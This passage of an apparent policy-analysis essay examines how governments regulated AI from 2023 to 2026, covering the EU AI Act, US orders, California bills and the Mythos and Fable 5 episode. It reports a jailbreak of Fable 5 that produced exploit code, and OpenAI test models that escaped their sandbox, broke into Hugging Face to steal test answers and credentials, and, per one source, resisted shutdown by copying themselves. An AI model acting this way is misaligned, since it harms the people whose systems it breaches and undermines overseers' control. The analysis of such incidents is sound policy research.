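The negotiators reached a compromise in December. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source developers have lighter obligations. Stricter duties, including testing and the reporting of serious incidents, apply to models that could pose "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model could do so if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which only a handful of models had reached at the time.

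The EU AI Act took effect in August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models followed a year later. According to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), the Commission's 2021 proposal came before ChatGPT made AI widely accessible. The EU would have had an AI Act without ChatGPT, probably with some provisions on general-purpose systems. The separate, tiered rules for the models themselves are the part most plausibly due to the events of 2023.

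### The American executive order

President Joe Biden signed his order on AI on October 30, 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It instructed agencies to address discrimination, privacy, the effects of AI on workers, and national security. Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After ChatGPT, Washington Still Working Out its Relationship to AI* (2023) also mentions standards for safety and for identifying AI-made content, as well as grants for researchers and small businesses. Many of the discrimination and privacy provisions continued the 2022 Blueprint.

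The newest part concerned the most powerful models. Developers planning to train a system larger than any then in existence had to tell the government and share their safety test results. Biden did not need a new law for this because he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents require information from industry for national defence.

Several policy entrepreneurs used the opening. White House officials had already obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies in July. Bordelon (2023) reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about long-term risks from AI, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Bordelon also described the objection that this network crowded out other concerns and benefited leading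 AI companies with ties to it. The Daily Beast said in *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with Open Philanthropy funding, "heavily shaped" the order. That may be true of the reporting duty, but it is hard to believe of the whole order, which also covered tenant screening and immigration.

Biden's order depended on his party staying in office. The Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, calling it a hindrance to innovation. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule for the reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when Donald Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025. He revoked the order that day. The revocation followed a change in the politics stream, brought about by an election, rather than an accident or release that discredited the order. Congress had never put the reporting duty into law,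 so Trump could end it without new legislation. The American AI Safety Institute, which had grown out of the order, survived, much as Downs would have predicted, though its new name dropped the word "safety".

Congress held hearings and private forums on AI in 2023 but had passed no general law on it by the end of 2025. It did act on one kind of visible harm. In October 2023, a classmate used AI to make fake nude pictures of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and other girls, and spread them on social media. The Take It Down Act, which the House approved by 409 votes to 2 and Trump signed in May 2025, requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint. On this issue, the victims could testify, the remedy was simple, and hardly anybody wanted to defend the activity.

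### California's two bills

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued them over catastrophes such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement, co-sponsored the bill.

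OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and, after Wiener made many of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both houses of California's legislature passed the bill by wide margins in August.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored whether anyone was using them in risky settings, so it could give the public a false sense of security. He also asked a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help develop an alternative. Companies' opposition surely mattered, but outsiders can't tell how much. Newsom had signed other AI bills that month, including several on deceptive election videos and one requiring developers to describe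 their training data.

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which he expanded after the experts published their report in June. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect employees who warn of serious dangers. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. It omits the earlier bill's audits, shutdown requirement and special liability for catastrophes. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, most other large developers opposed it less strongly than its predecessor, and Newsom signed it exactly one year after his veto.

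| Policy | Problem | Proposal | Politics | Policy entrepreneurs | Did coupling occur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit and UK institute, 2023 | Extreme risks from frontier models | Summit idea from 2018 and a new taskforce | Sunak wanted growth and a global role | Sunak, Hogarth, heads of three AI companies | Yes, but only for non-binding measures |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, 2023–24 | A law based on uses missed the models | Council draft, then Parliament's tiers | Parliament against France, Germany and Italy | Benifei and Tudorache | Yes, within a law already in progress |
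| US executive order, 2023 | Discrimination, job losses and security | 2022 Blueprint and new reporting duties | Sympathetic president, divided Congress | White House staff, outside policy groups | Yes, until the presidency changed hands |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Catastrophic misuse or loss of control | Safety plans, audits and liability | Legislature in favour, governor against | Wiener and AI safety groups | No, the governor vetoed it |
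| SB 53, 2025 | Secrecy about serious risks | Expert report and parts of SB 1047 | Weaker industry opposition, governor in favour | Wiener | Yes |

Governments found it hard to make policy that was both quick and lasting. Biden issued his executive order eleven months after ChatGPT's launch, and it lasted less than fifteen months. SB 53 came nearly three years after the launch, so the original burst of attention contributed little to it. By then, advocates had an organisation, a text and a failed attempt to learn from. The EU's response was both quick and lasting because it already had a bill in progress when ChatGPT launched.

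### ChatGPT or the warnings about it?

Some of these policies may owe more to the experts who warned about AI in 2023 than to ChatGPT itself. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that studies extreme risks, organised the first of the two main letters, which called for a pause in March. Within weeks, groups in the United States and the EU were pressing lawmakers to rein in OpenAI, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Some of the researchers whose work the letter cited rejected it, and critics accused the institute of putting imagined apocalypses ahead of present problems.

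Britain provides the best evidence that the letters influenced policy. ChatGPT had been available for months when the government called regulation premature and set up a taskforce to promote AI. The government began to frame AI differently only after the pause letter, and it announced the summit about a week after the extinction statement. Tudorache told ITPro Today that Sunak had begun to sound the alarm in earnest only after the March letter, and that until then everyone in Britain "was asleep at the wheel". Tudorache was not neutral, since he was defending the EU's approach against Sunak's, but the dates support his account.

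The letters mattered less in Brussels. Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation, calls summit on emerging tech* describes the parliamentarians' letter as almost a direct response to the call for a pause, but the parliamentarians disagreed with that call's "more alarmist statements". Their own reasons, quoted in The Next Web's *EU lawmakers fear AI moving too fast, call for global oversight*, were "widespread public access to powerful AI" and the rapid improvement of such systems. The pause letter may have determined when they wrote, but the EU's member states had been drafting rules for general-purpose systems long before it.

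Warnings about AI had also failed before. In 2014, Stephen Hawking said that AI could end the human race, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the same danger. In 2018, the House of Lords committee considered the prospect of superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane". In 2023, the people who had built a chatbot gave similar warnings to a prime minister who could try it for himself.

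Expert warnings about AI had little effect before ChatGPT, and Britain's first response to ChatGPT, before the new warnings, was mostly to promote AI. This suggests that ChatGPT drew attention to AI and that experts framed it as a risk. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI released GPT-4 eight days before the pause letter, and governments usually need some months to change course. The letters also don't explain the parts of Biden's order on privacy or discrimination, which came from older debates.

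The letters also seem to have influenced officials more than the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that communication about existential risk has not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect extinction with their own lives. If they are right, this helps explain why Britain could put off its promised bill with so little political damage.

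### Did the companies gain most?

A more suspicious reading is that the warnings succeeded because they suited the companies. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* contrasts the tobacco industry, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, with AI executives, who talk about enormous future dangers and so draw attention away from the harm their products already do.

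Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, make a broader argument that does not depend on anyone's motives. They treat ChatGPT's launch and the spread of generative AI as a focusing event that further concentrated power in large technology companies. Khanal and colleagues argue that these companies are now influential in all three of Kingdon's supposedly independent streams:

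- In the problem stream, they fund academic research, hire leading researchers and own the platforms through which people get news. DataEthics' *Big Tech Is Still Pulling the Strings in Politics* quotes their further claim that generative AI can help companies spot emerging issues and frame them first.
- In the policy stream, they own the infrastructure that governments use. A solution that runs on their products is cheaper and looks more feasible than one that does not.
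- In the politics stream, they spend money on lobbying and on political actors, and officials move between government and the industry.

Khanal and colleagues also add a fourth stream for technology, which the same companies control. They conclude that the streams lose their independence and that governments will find it harder to hold the companies to account.

British politics offers some support for this. In opposition, Peter Kyle demanded binding rules. Nine months later, as technology secretary, he said he was dealing with companies that were "outspending our entire British state" on innovation, and that this required the kind of statecraft normally reserved for other countries. Ritchie and colleagues think fear of losing American investment may be one reason the rules were delayed. Araz Taeihagh says in NUS's *Big Tech doesn’t just build the tools, it shapes the rules* that he and his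 co-authors had expected more clashes between companies and governments, but found something closer to "symbiosis".

In this argument, "focusing event" loosely means an event that increased a group's power, which is different from moving a problem onto the agenda and harder to measure. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington grew by nearly 170% in three years. That growth could mean that the companies had more influence or that they had more to fear, so lobbying figures can't show whether their power increased.

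The laws that companies opposed are a better test, and the results are mixed. The EU adopted binding duties for general-purpose models despite years of lobbying, though negotiators softened them at the end. The softening was partly a victory for Mistral, a far smaller company than Google or Microsoft, and for the governments backing it. California's legislature passed SB 1047 over the objections of some of the richest companies in the world. The governor vetoed it, but the state enacted another law a year later. SB 1047 is also a problem for AlgorithmWatch's argument, because the bill treated catastrophe as a real risk and most of the leading developers opposed it. Perhaps talk of catastrophe is useful to developers only until lawmakers use it to make them liable.

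The record supports a narrower claim than the theory, that large developers could often weaken a proposal but could not reliably stop one. SB 53 could still be said to fit the theory, because the companies got a weaker bill. But if defeats for regulation and compromises both show the companies' power, very little could count against the theory. Khanal and colleagues have moved toward the narrower claim. In *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2026), they still credit the companies with unprecedented influence, but add that the effects of that influence depend on institutional and political constraints.

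The industry's clearest defeat came in Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. OpenAI had already sought protection from such laws. Governors, child-safety groups and state officials from both parties objected to the ban, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. In December, Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal any of them, and SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026.

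## Why did the US government act on Claude Mythos before any visible disaster?

At the end of 2025, the Trump administration was trying to stop American states from regulating AI. Six months later, its Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, and the company then had to withdraw them everywhere. Neither the government nor Anthropic described any theft, blackout or injury that the models had caused. The Mythos models are therefore the case hardest to reconcile with the view that governments don't act on releases that have caused no harm.

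However, the government responded several times, and to different things. In April it reacted to an announcement, and in June to a report that researchers had got around a safeguard. The June response is weaker evidence that a harmless release can be enough to prompt government action.

### From an announcement to an executive order

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important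 software, so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned bank chiefs about the model at a Treasury meeting. Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* says the heads of five systemically important banks attended, meaning banks whose failure could endanger the financial system. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) makes the meeting sound like an emergency, but mentions that many of the executives were already in Washington for another event. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television.

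Vice President JD Vance was alarmed too. According to SarkariForms' *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, he told the heads of the largest AI companies that such models threatened small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, which local governments could not defend.

By early May the administration was reportedly planning to vet the most advanced models before release. The title of a podcast by Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026), *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, compared the idea to the FDA, which approves medicines. Developers also agreed to give unreleased models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*.

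The White House invited company leaders to watch President Trump sign an executive order on May 21, then called off the ceremony. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) attributes the cancellation to a few last-minute calls, even though the draft disclaimed any mandatory authority. Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2 (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

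The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems were "covered frontier models". Developers could then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate fixes for software flaws. It explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

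The main change from the May draft was that the government's early access became shorter. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14. Even after the cut, the White House was keen to deny that it was regulating anything, and called oversight of AI models "government overreach" in a social media post that the law firm King & Spalding quotes.

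### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was the same underlying model with strong safeguards, and anyone could use it.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. ABC News (2026) reported that the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everybody. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and said it would obey the directive but disagreed with it.

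The government lifted the controls in steps. On June 26 it allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for what a Commerce Department letter called "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 American companies, agencies and other institutions. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

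Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stopped the technique behind the dispute in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about misuse and computing power for joint research. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it is unclear which of these changes satisfied the Commerce Department.

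### Was there a failure behind the order?

Researchers at Amazon had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get past its safeguards, by wording requests in an unusual way. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. The technique led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of the researchers' report and acted.

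The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version as told by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws the jailbroken model found were minor and already known, and that other companies' models could find them without a jailbreak.

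Anthropic's later testing supports its position on the technical point, though the company was judging its own product. Less capable models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including several of its older ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* calls it an "oddity" that the abilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge. But Anthropic's first statement described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix it. The company did not mention the demonstration code until June 30, which makes the government's alarm easier to understand.

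A safeguard had failed in a researcher's test, with no known victim. That gave officials someone to blame, which an ordinary capability release does not. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerability had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). As with the false missile alert in Hawaii, the dispute was over who had mishandled a failure that hurt nobody.

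But the failed safeguard explains the order only when combined with the earlier alarm about Mythos. If officials had objected only to what Amazon's researchers had made Fable 5 do, they would have had to restrict many models already on sale. CyberScoop reports that officials feared more serious jailbreaks would soon follow and unlock the abilities that Anthropic had called dangerous in April.

The government may also have acted because of its existing dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk" in February, and the two were still fighting over that designation in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to remove the company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out, and finds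 no clear reason why the order did not cover other companies' models.

The feud may well have made the order harsher, but it does not explain the April meeting with the banks, where officials treated Anthropic's warning as credible. Within two weeks of the order, the government also intervened in the release of an OpenAI model.

### Why was Mythos different from earlier releases?

GPT-3's developers had warned of misinformation, spam and fraud, which might affect anybody. Anthropic warned of cyberattacks on the software behind banks, hospitals and power grids. These organisations could tell that the warning applied to them, and many already had security staff, regulators and trade associations. In Birkland's terms, the possible harm fell on a community of interest, and the Treasury could call some of its members to a meeting.

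Officials also had to infer less than they would have to act on a warning about extinction. They already knew what cyberattacks do, since hospitals, schools and government agencies had suffered them for years. They did not know whether AI would make such attacks much more common. Bird flu had raised a similar concern, because the disease was familiar and people feared that it would start to spread.

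The government could also turn to existing institutions to deal with hacking, including the NSA, the National Cyber Director, the Treasury and the agency that protects critical infrastructure, whereas it is hard to say which agency should act on persuasive fake news. Because the issue was framed as national security from the start, a president who had promised to remove burdens on AI companies could intervene without appearing to adopt his predecessor's policy. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, quotes an acquaintance from the national security world who said that "no one cared about AI until Mythos". This is an exaggeration, given the chip controls of 2022 and the attention to AI that followed ChatGPT, but it may be true of the speaker's colleagues.

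Anthropic had discussed the model with officials by the time of the announcement. The Treasury meeting took place the same day, so a long public outcry cannot have caused it. The early discussions depart from Birkland's criterion that policymakers and the public learn of a focusing event at virtually the same time. Those who knew early used the time to warn others instead of preparing a reassuring account, because the company that knew most about the danger was the one describing it.

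A developer's warning does not by itself explain why the government acted, since OpenAI had also withheld GPT-2. But with Claude Mythos, unlike GPT-2, outside partners could test the model on their own software and see whether it found real flaws, and anyone with the right expertise could check the evidence from repairs to well-known programs.

In April, hardly anyone stood to lose much from caution. Mythos Preview was not on public sale, so it had no large group of users to object to restrictions, and Anthropic had already imposed the most important one. In June, customers around the world lost access to a product they were using. The controls lasted 18 days, and Rozenshtein observed that both sides wanted to settle quickly, the government because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

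### A legal power that was already there

The Commerce Department could act on June 12 because it did not need a new law. Under the export control rules, it can privately notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

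Using such a letter to control access to an AI model was new, and lawyers doubted that it was legal. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16. The department cited a rule about military intelligence services in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted every foreign national.

The harder legal question is whether the user of a chatbot receives an export at all. The rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees the answer, but not the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), design or source code. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to a technology does not count as a release. The government could reply that foreign companies copy models by asking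 them huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. But the rules exempt finished software even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, so the possibility of copying does not seem to be enough to count as a release.

The House had already passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. As Rozenshtein notes, the bill suggests that members thought existing law did not clearly cover such users.

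These doubts made little practical difference in June. Anthropic obeyed from the first evening. A customer sued on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later. A contested power can be as useful as a secure one when the company complies immediately and the dispute ends before a court rules.

### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

The administration's next intervention, in late June, did not rely on export law. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

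OpenAI agreed. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and expected that it might have to release the model in stages. But it did not expect the government to approve each customer and limit the first group to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI presented the limited launch as part of its continuing cooperation with the government. After technical tests and talks with OpenAI executives, the White House cleared a general release for July 9, Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*.

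The GPT-5.6 request is better evidence than the Fable order that capability alone can prompt a restriction, because nobody had reported a jailbreak of GPT-5.6 that could explain it. But the request came while Fable 5 was still offline, and OpenAI could see what had happened to a competitor that, by the government's account, had refused a request. This sort of pressure is why the law firm commentary on Mondaq suggested that the voluntary framework might be close to mandatory in practice.

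The administration finished that framework by its early-August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials presented it to a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements. Both may be right if the companies agreed privately.

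The White House did not publish the framework's text. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which cites people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework covers closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. Open models, which anyone can download, are exempt. During the 30-day review, the framework limits employees' access to the model and requires secure storage and detailed logs.

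That exemption leaves a large gap if the danger is the ability itself, since an attacker can use an open model without any company's safeguards. It makes more sense for an administration that also wanted American companies to stay ahead of China.

The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* links the framework's completion to a different event, noting that it came weeks after AI agents broke into real companies in July. The break-ins may have made companies more willing to take part, but they could not have caused the framework, because Trump had ordered it and set its deadline on June 2.

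### Was the response improvised?

Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He thought Biden's proposed AI rules were flawed and too complex, but at least predictable. He also found it odd that the bureau that stopped Fable 5 was allowing sales of advanced chips to China. The introduction to *Emergency Pod*, Schneider's interview with Chris McGuire (2026), contains a similar complaint that Canadians could not use the models while chips to make such models could still reach China.

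Others objected to the lack of process. *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) described the order as further evidence that the country needed a more stable regulatory system. Anthropic was in an awkward position because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block dangerous models, though he had also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the order, the company repeated that it supported such a power if it came from a law with clear and fair procedures.

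The government argued that it had little choice. According to Sacks, a credible partner of both sides had demonstrated a grave weakness, Anthropic would not act, and the government reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds this case persuasive. It argues that if a jailbreak might give foreigners access to dangerous abilities, officials should stop the access first and settle the technical questions afterwards, because they cannot take the abilities back once they have spread.

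This is a good argument for a pause of a few days, but a weaker one for an 18-day pause over abilities that many other models shared. It also doesn't explain why the letter gave Anthropic so little detail about what to fix, or why the letter covered the company's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that Anthropic might have needed some of them to repair the safeguards.

The timing was partly bad luck. Trump had ordered a testing process on June 2, and Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, when the agencies still had almost two months to design the process. Officials therefore had no agreed test to apply. Forlini (2026) reports that even after the June controversy, only a select group of companies would know the details of the rules. There is a plausible reason for the classified tests that the June order provided for, since a detailed list of dangerous hacking tasks could help an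 attacker. It is harder to see why the general definitions or the way of choosing trusted partners should also be secret.

### A policy window or the use of existing power?

The administration's five main actions had different causes and legal bases, and "policy window" describes some of them much better than others.

| Action in 2026 | What came shortly before | Basis | Binding on companies? | How long it lasted |
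|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing of bank chiefs, April 7 | Announcement of Mythos Preview | None needed | No | One meeting |
| Executive order, June 2 | Two months of concern about Mythos | President's authority over agencies | No | No end date |
| Export control letter, June 12 | Amazon's report of a jailbreak | Export control law, in a disputed reading | Yes | 18 days |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6, late June | A month of previews for officials | Company's consent | No | About two weeks |
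| Testing framework, August | The June 2 order | The June 2 order | No | No end date |

The June 2 order fits Kingdon's account fairly well. Mythos had made officials recognise a problem, and a proposal was available because CAISI and its predecessor had been testing models with developers for nearly two years. The politics had also changed without an election. The president who signed the order was the same one who had revoked Biden's reporting duty on his first day back in office, so Mythos is a likelier cause than a change of government. Anthropic acted to some extent as a policy entrepreneur, because it had publicised the danger and, by its own account, worked closely with the agencies while they developed the approach. The window was fairly narrow, though. A few phone calls delayed the order by twelve days, and the signed version asked less of companies than the draft had.

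The export control letter is better described as the use of an existing power. Nobody had to persuade Congress or wait for favourable politics, and there is little sign that anyone was promoting a ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models before Amazon's report. The Commerce Department used this power regularly and was now applying it to something new. President Clinton also relied on existing power when he banned federal funding for human cloning after Dolly, but he set a general rule, whereas the June letter named two products from one company and left no rule in place when it ended.

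The Commerce Department's intervention may have changed what companies expect. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that developers and their customers worried about the government's willingness to intervene. A company planning a release now has to consider that the department might intervene again, whether or not a court would eventually uphold the action.

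The most durable limits on Mythos-class hacking abilities came from Anthropic, which chose not to sell Mythos Preview to the public and built the safeguards in Fable 5. In October 2026, Anthropic was still using a programme with three levels of access to decide which security professionals could use its models with fewer restrictions. The government had added a review before release, but no law required Anthropic or anyone else to take part.

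## Did an incident and a resignation move Congress more than releases did?

The executive branch handled Claude Mythos mostly by itself, using an old export power and voluntary agreements. Congress became more involved after three later events, all within eight weeks. In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. On September 3, it released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic.

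The break-in and the resignation each led to more visible activity in Congress than the release did. But none of the three had led to a federal law on the safety of advanced AI by early December, so they can only be compared by their effects on attention and the agenda.

### The Hugging Face breach

On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that it had caught an intruder. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole attack to an autonomous AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself. The company did not yet know which model was involved or who was running it. Five days later, OpenAI said the models were its own.

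OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been measuring how well its models could hack with some of their safeguards turned off. These included a version of GPT-5.6 and a more capable prototype that the company never intended to release. The models were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment. Without being told to, they reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers, and broke in to get them.

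The breach caused limited visible harm. The models got into some internal datasets and obtained several credentials, such as passwords and digital keys. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public, but it was still checking whether the breach had reached customers' data. OpenAI later found that the models behind the breach had also entered four accounts on other services.

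After most disasters, the victims help keep up the pressure for change. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Once it knew, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He also praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and proposed broad access to AI for every defender, rather than regulation (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). That proposal suited a company whose business is sharing AI models.

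The breach was also one of a series. The day before its announcement about Hugging Face, OpenAI had described how another unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to the software site GitHub. According to The Business Journal (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their incidents about a week apart. In early August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents running on GPT-5.6 had taken two unauthorised actions in its tests. Kingdon's transport officials had started to mention aviation accidents after two crashes within a year, while members of Congress heard about several AI failures of the same type within a few weeks.

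### A kill switch bill that was already written

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

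The published text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a time stamp of July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI took responsibility. The sponsors therefore can't have written that draft in response to news of the breach.

The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic is a more likely influence. Lieu wrote that Washington had been forced to "improvise with a blunt trade instrument", with no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), cites both the order and the breach. If the order prompted the draft, the proposal came from a release and the government's clumsy reaction to it. The breach then gave the sponsors a much more compelling example when they introduced the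 bill. This is Kingdon's coupling on a small scale, with the solution ready before the problem that made it newsworthy.

The bill is not especially well suited to the breach. It would let the government order a shutdown only after a "covered incident", which excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the models left the controlled environment, but the bill's text is unclear on this. A shutdown requirement probably would not have helped anyway, because OpenAI could turn the models off once it knew what they were doing. According to a letter from House Democrats, it failed to notice for several days.

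Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the separate difficulty that models have been caught resisting shutdown, for instance by copying themselves elsewhere. The bill counts sabotage of a shutdown instruction as a covered incident, but the government's remedy would then be to order another shutdown, which the model could also resist.

Formal inquiries took longer. On August 4, a group of Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it decides that a model is a threat to national security. Their letter, published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), focused mostly on the handling of Mythos, which they called opaque and unpredictable. They also called the breach "a dramatic example" of the risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*.

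On August 10, twenty days after OpenAI's disclosure, 29 House Democrats sent the company 23 questions about the incident and called for hearings and a full investigation. They asked when OpenAI found out, whether anybody had warned it, and how often its models had escaped before (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). In a follow-up, Casar called OpenAI's unwillingness to provide the information "deeply concerning" and set a new deadline of September 15. He sent a similar letter to Anthropic about three incidents there.

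The letters kept the subject on some members' agendas, but the Democrats were in the minority and could not call hearings or issue subpoenas by themselves.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

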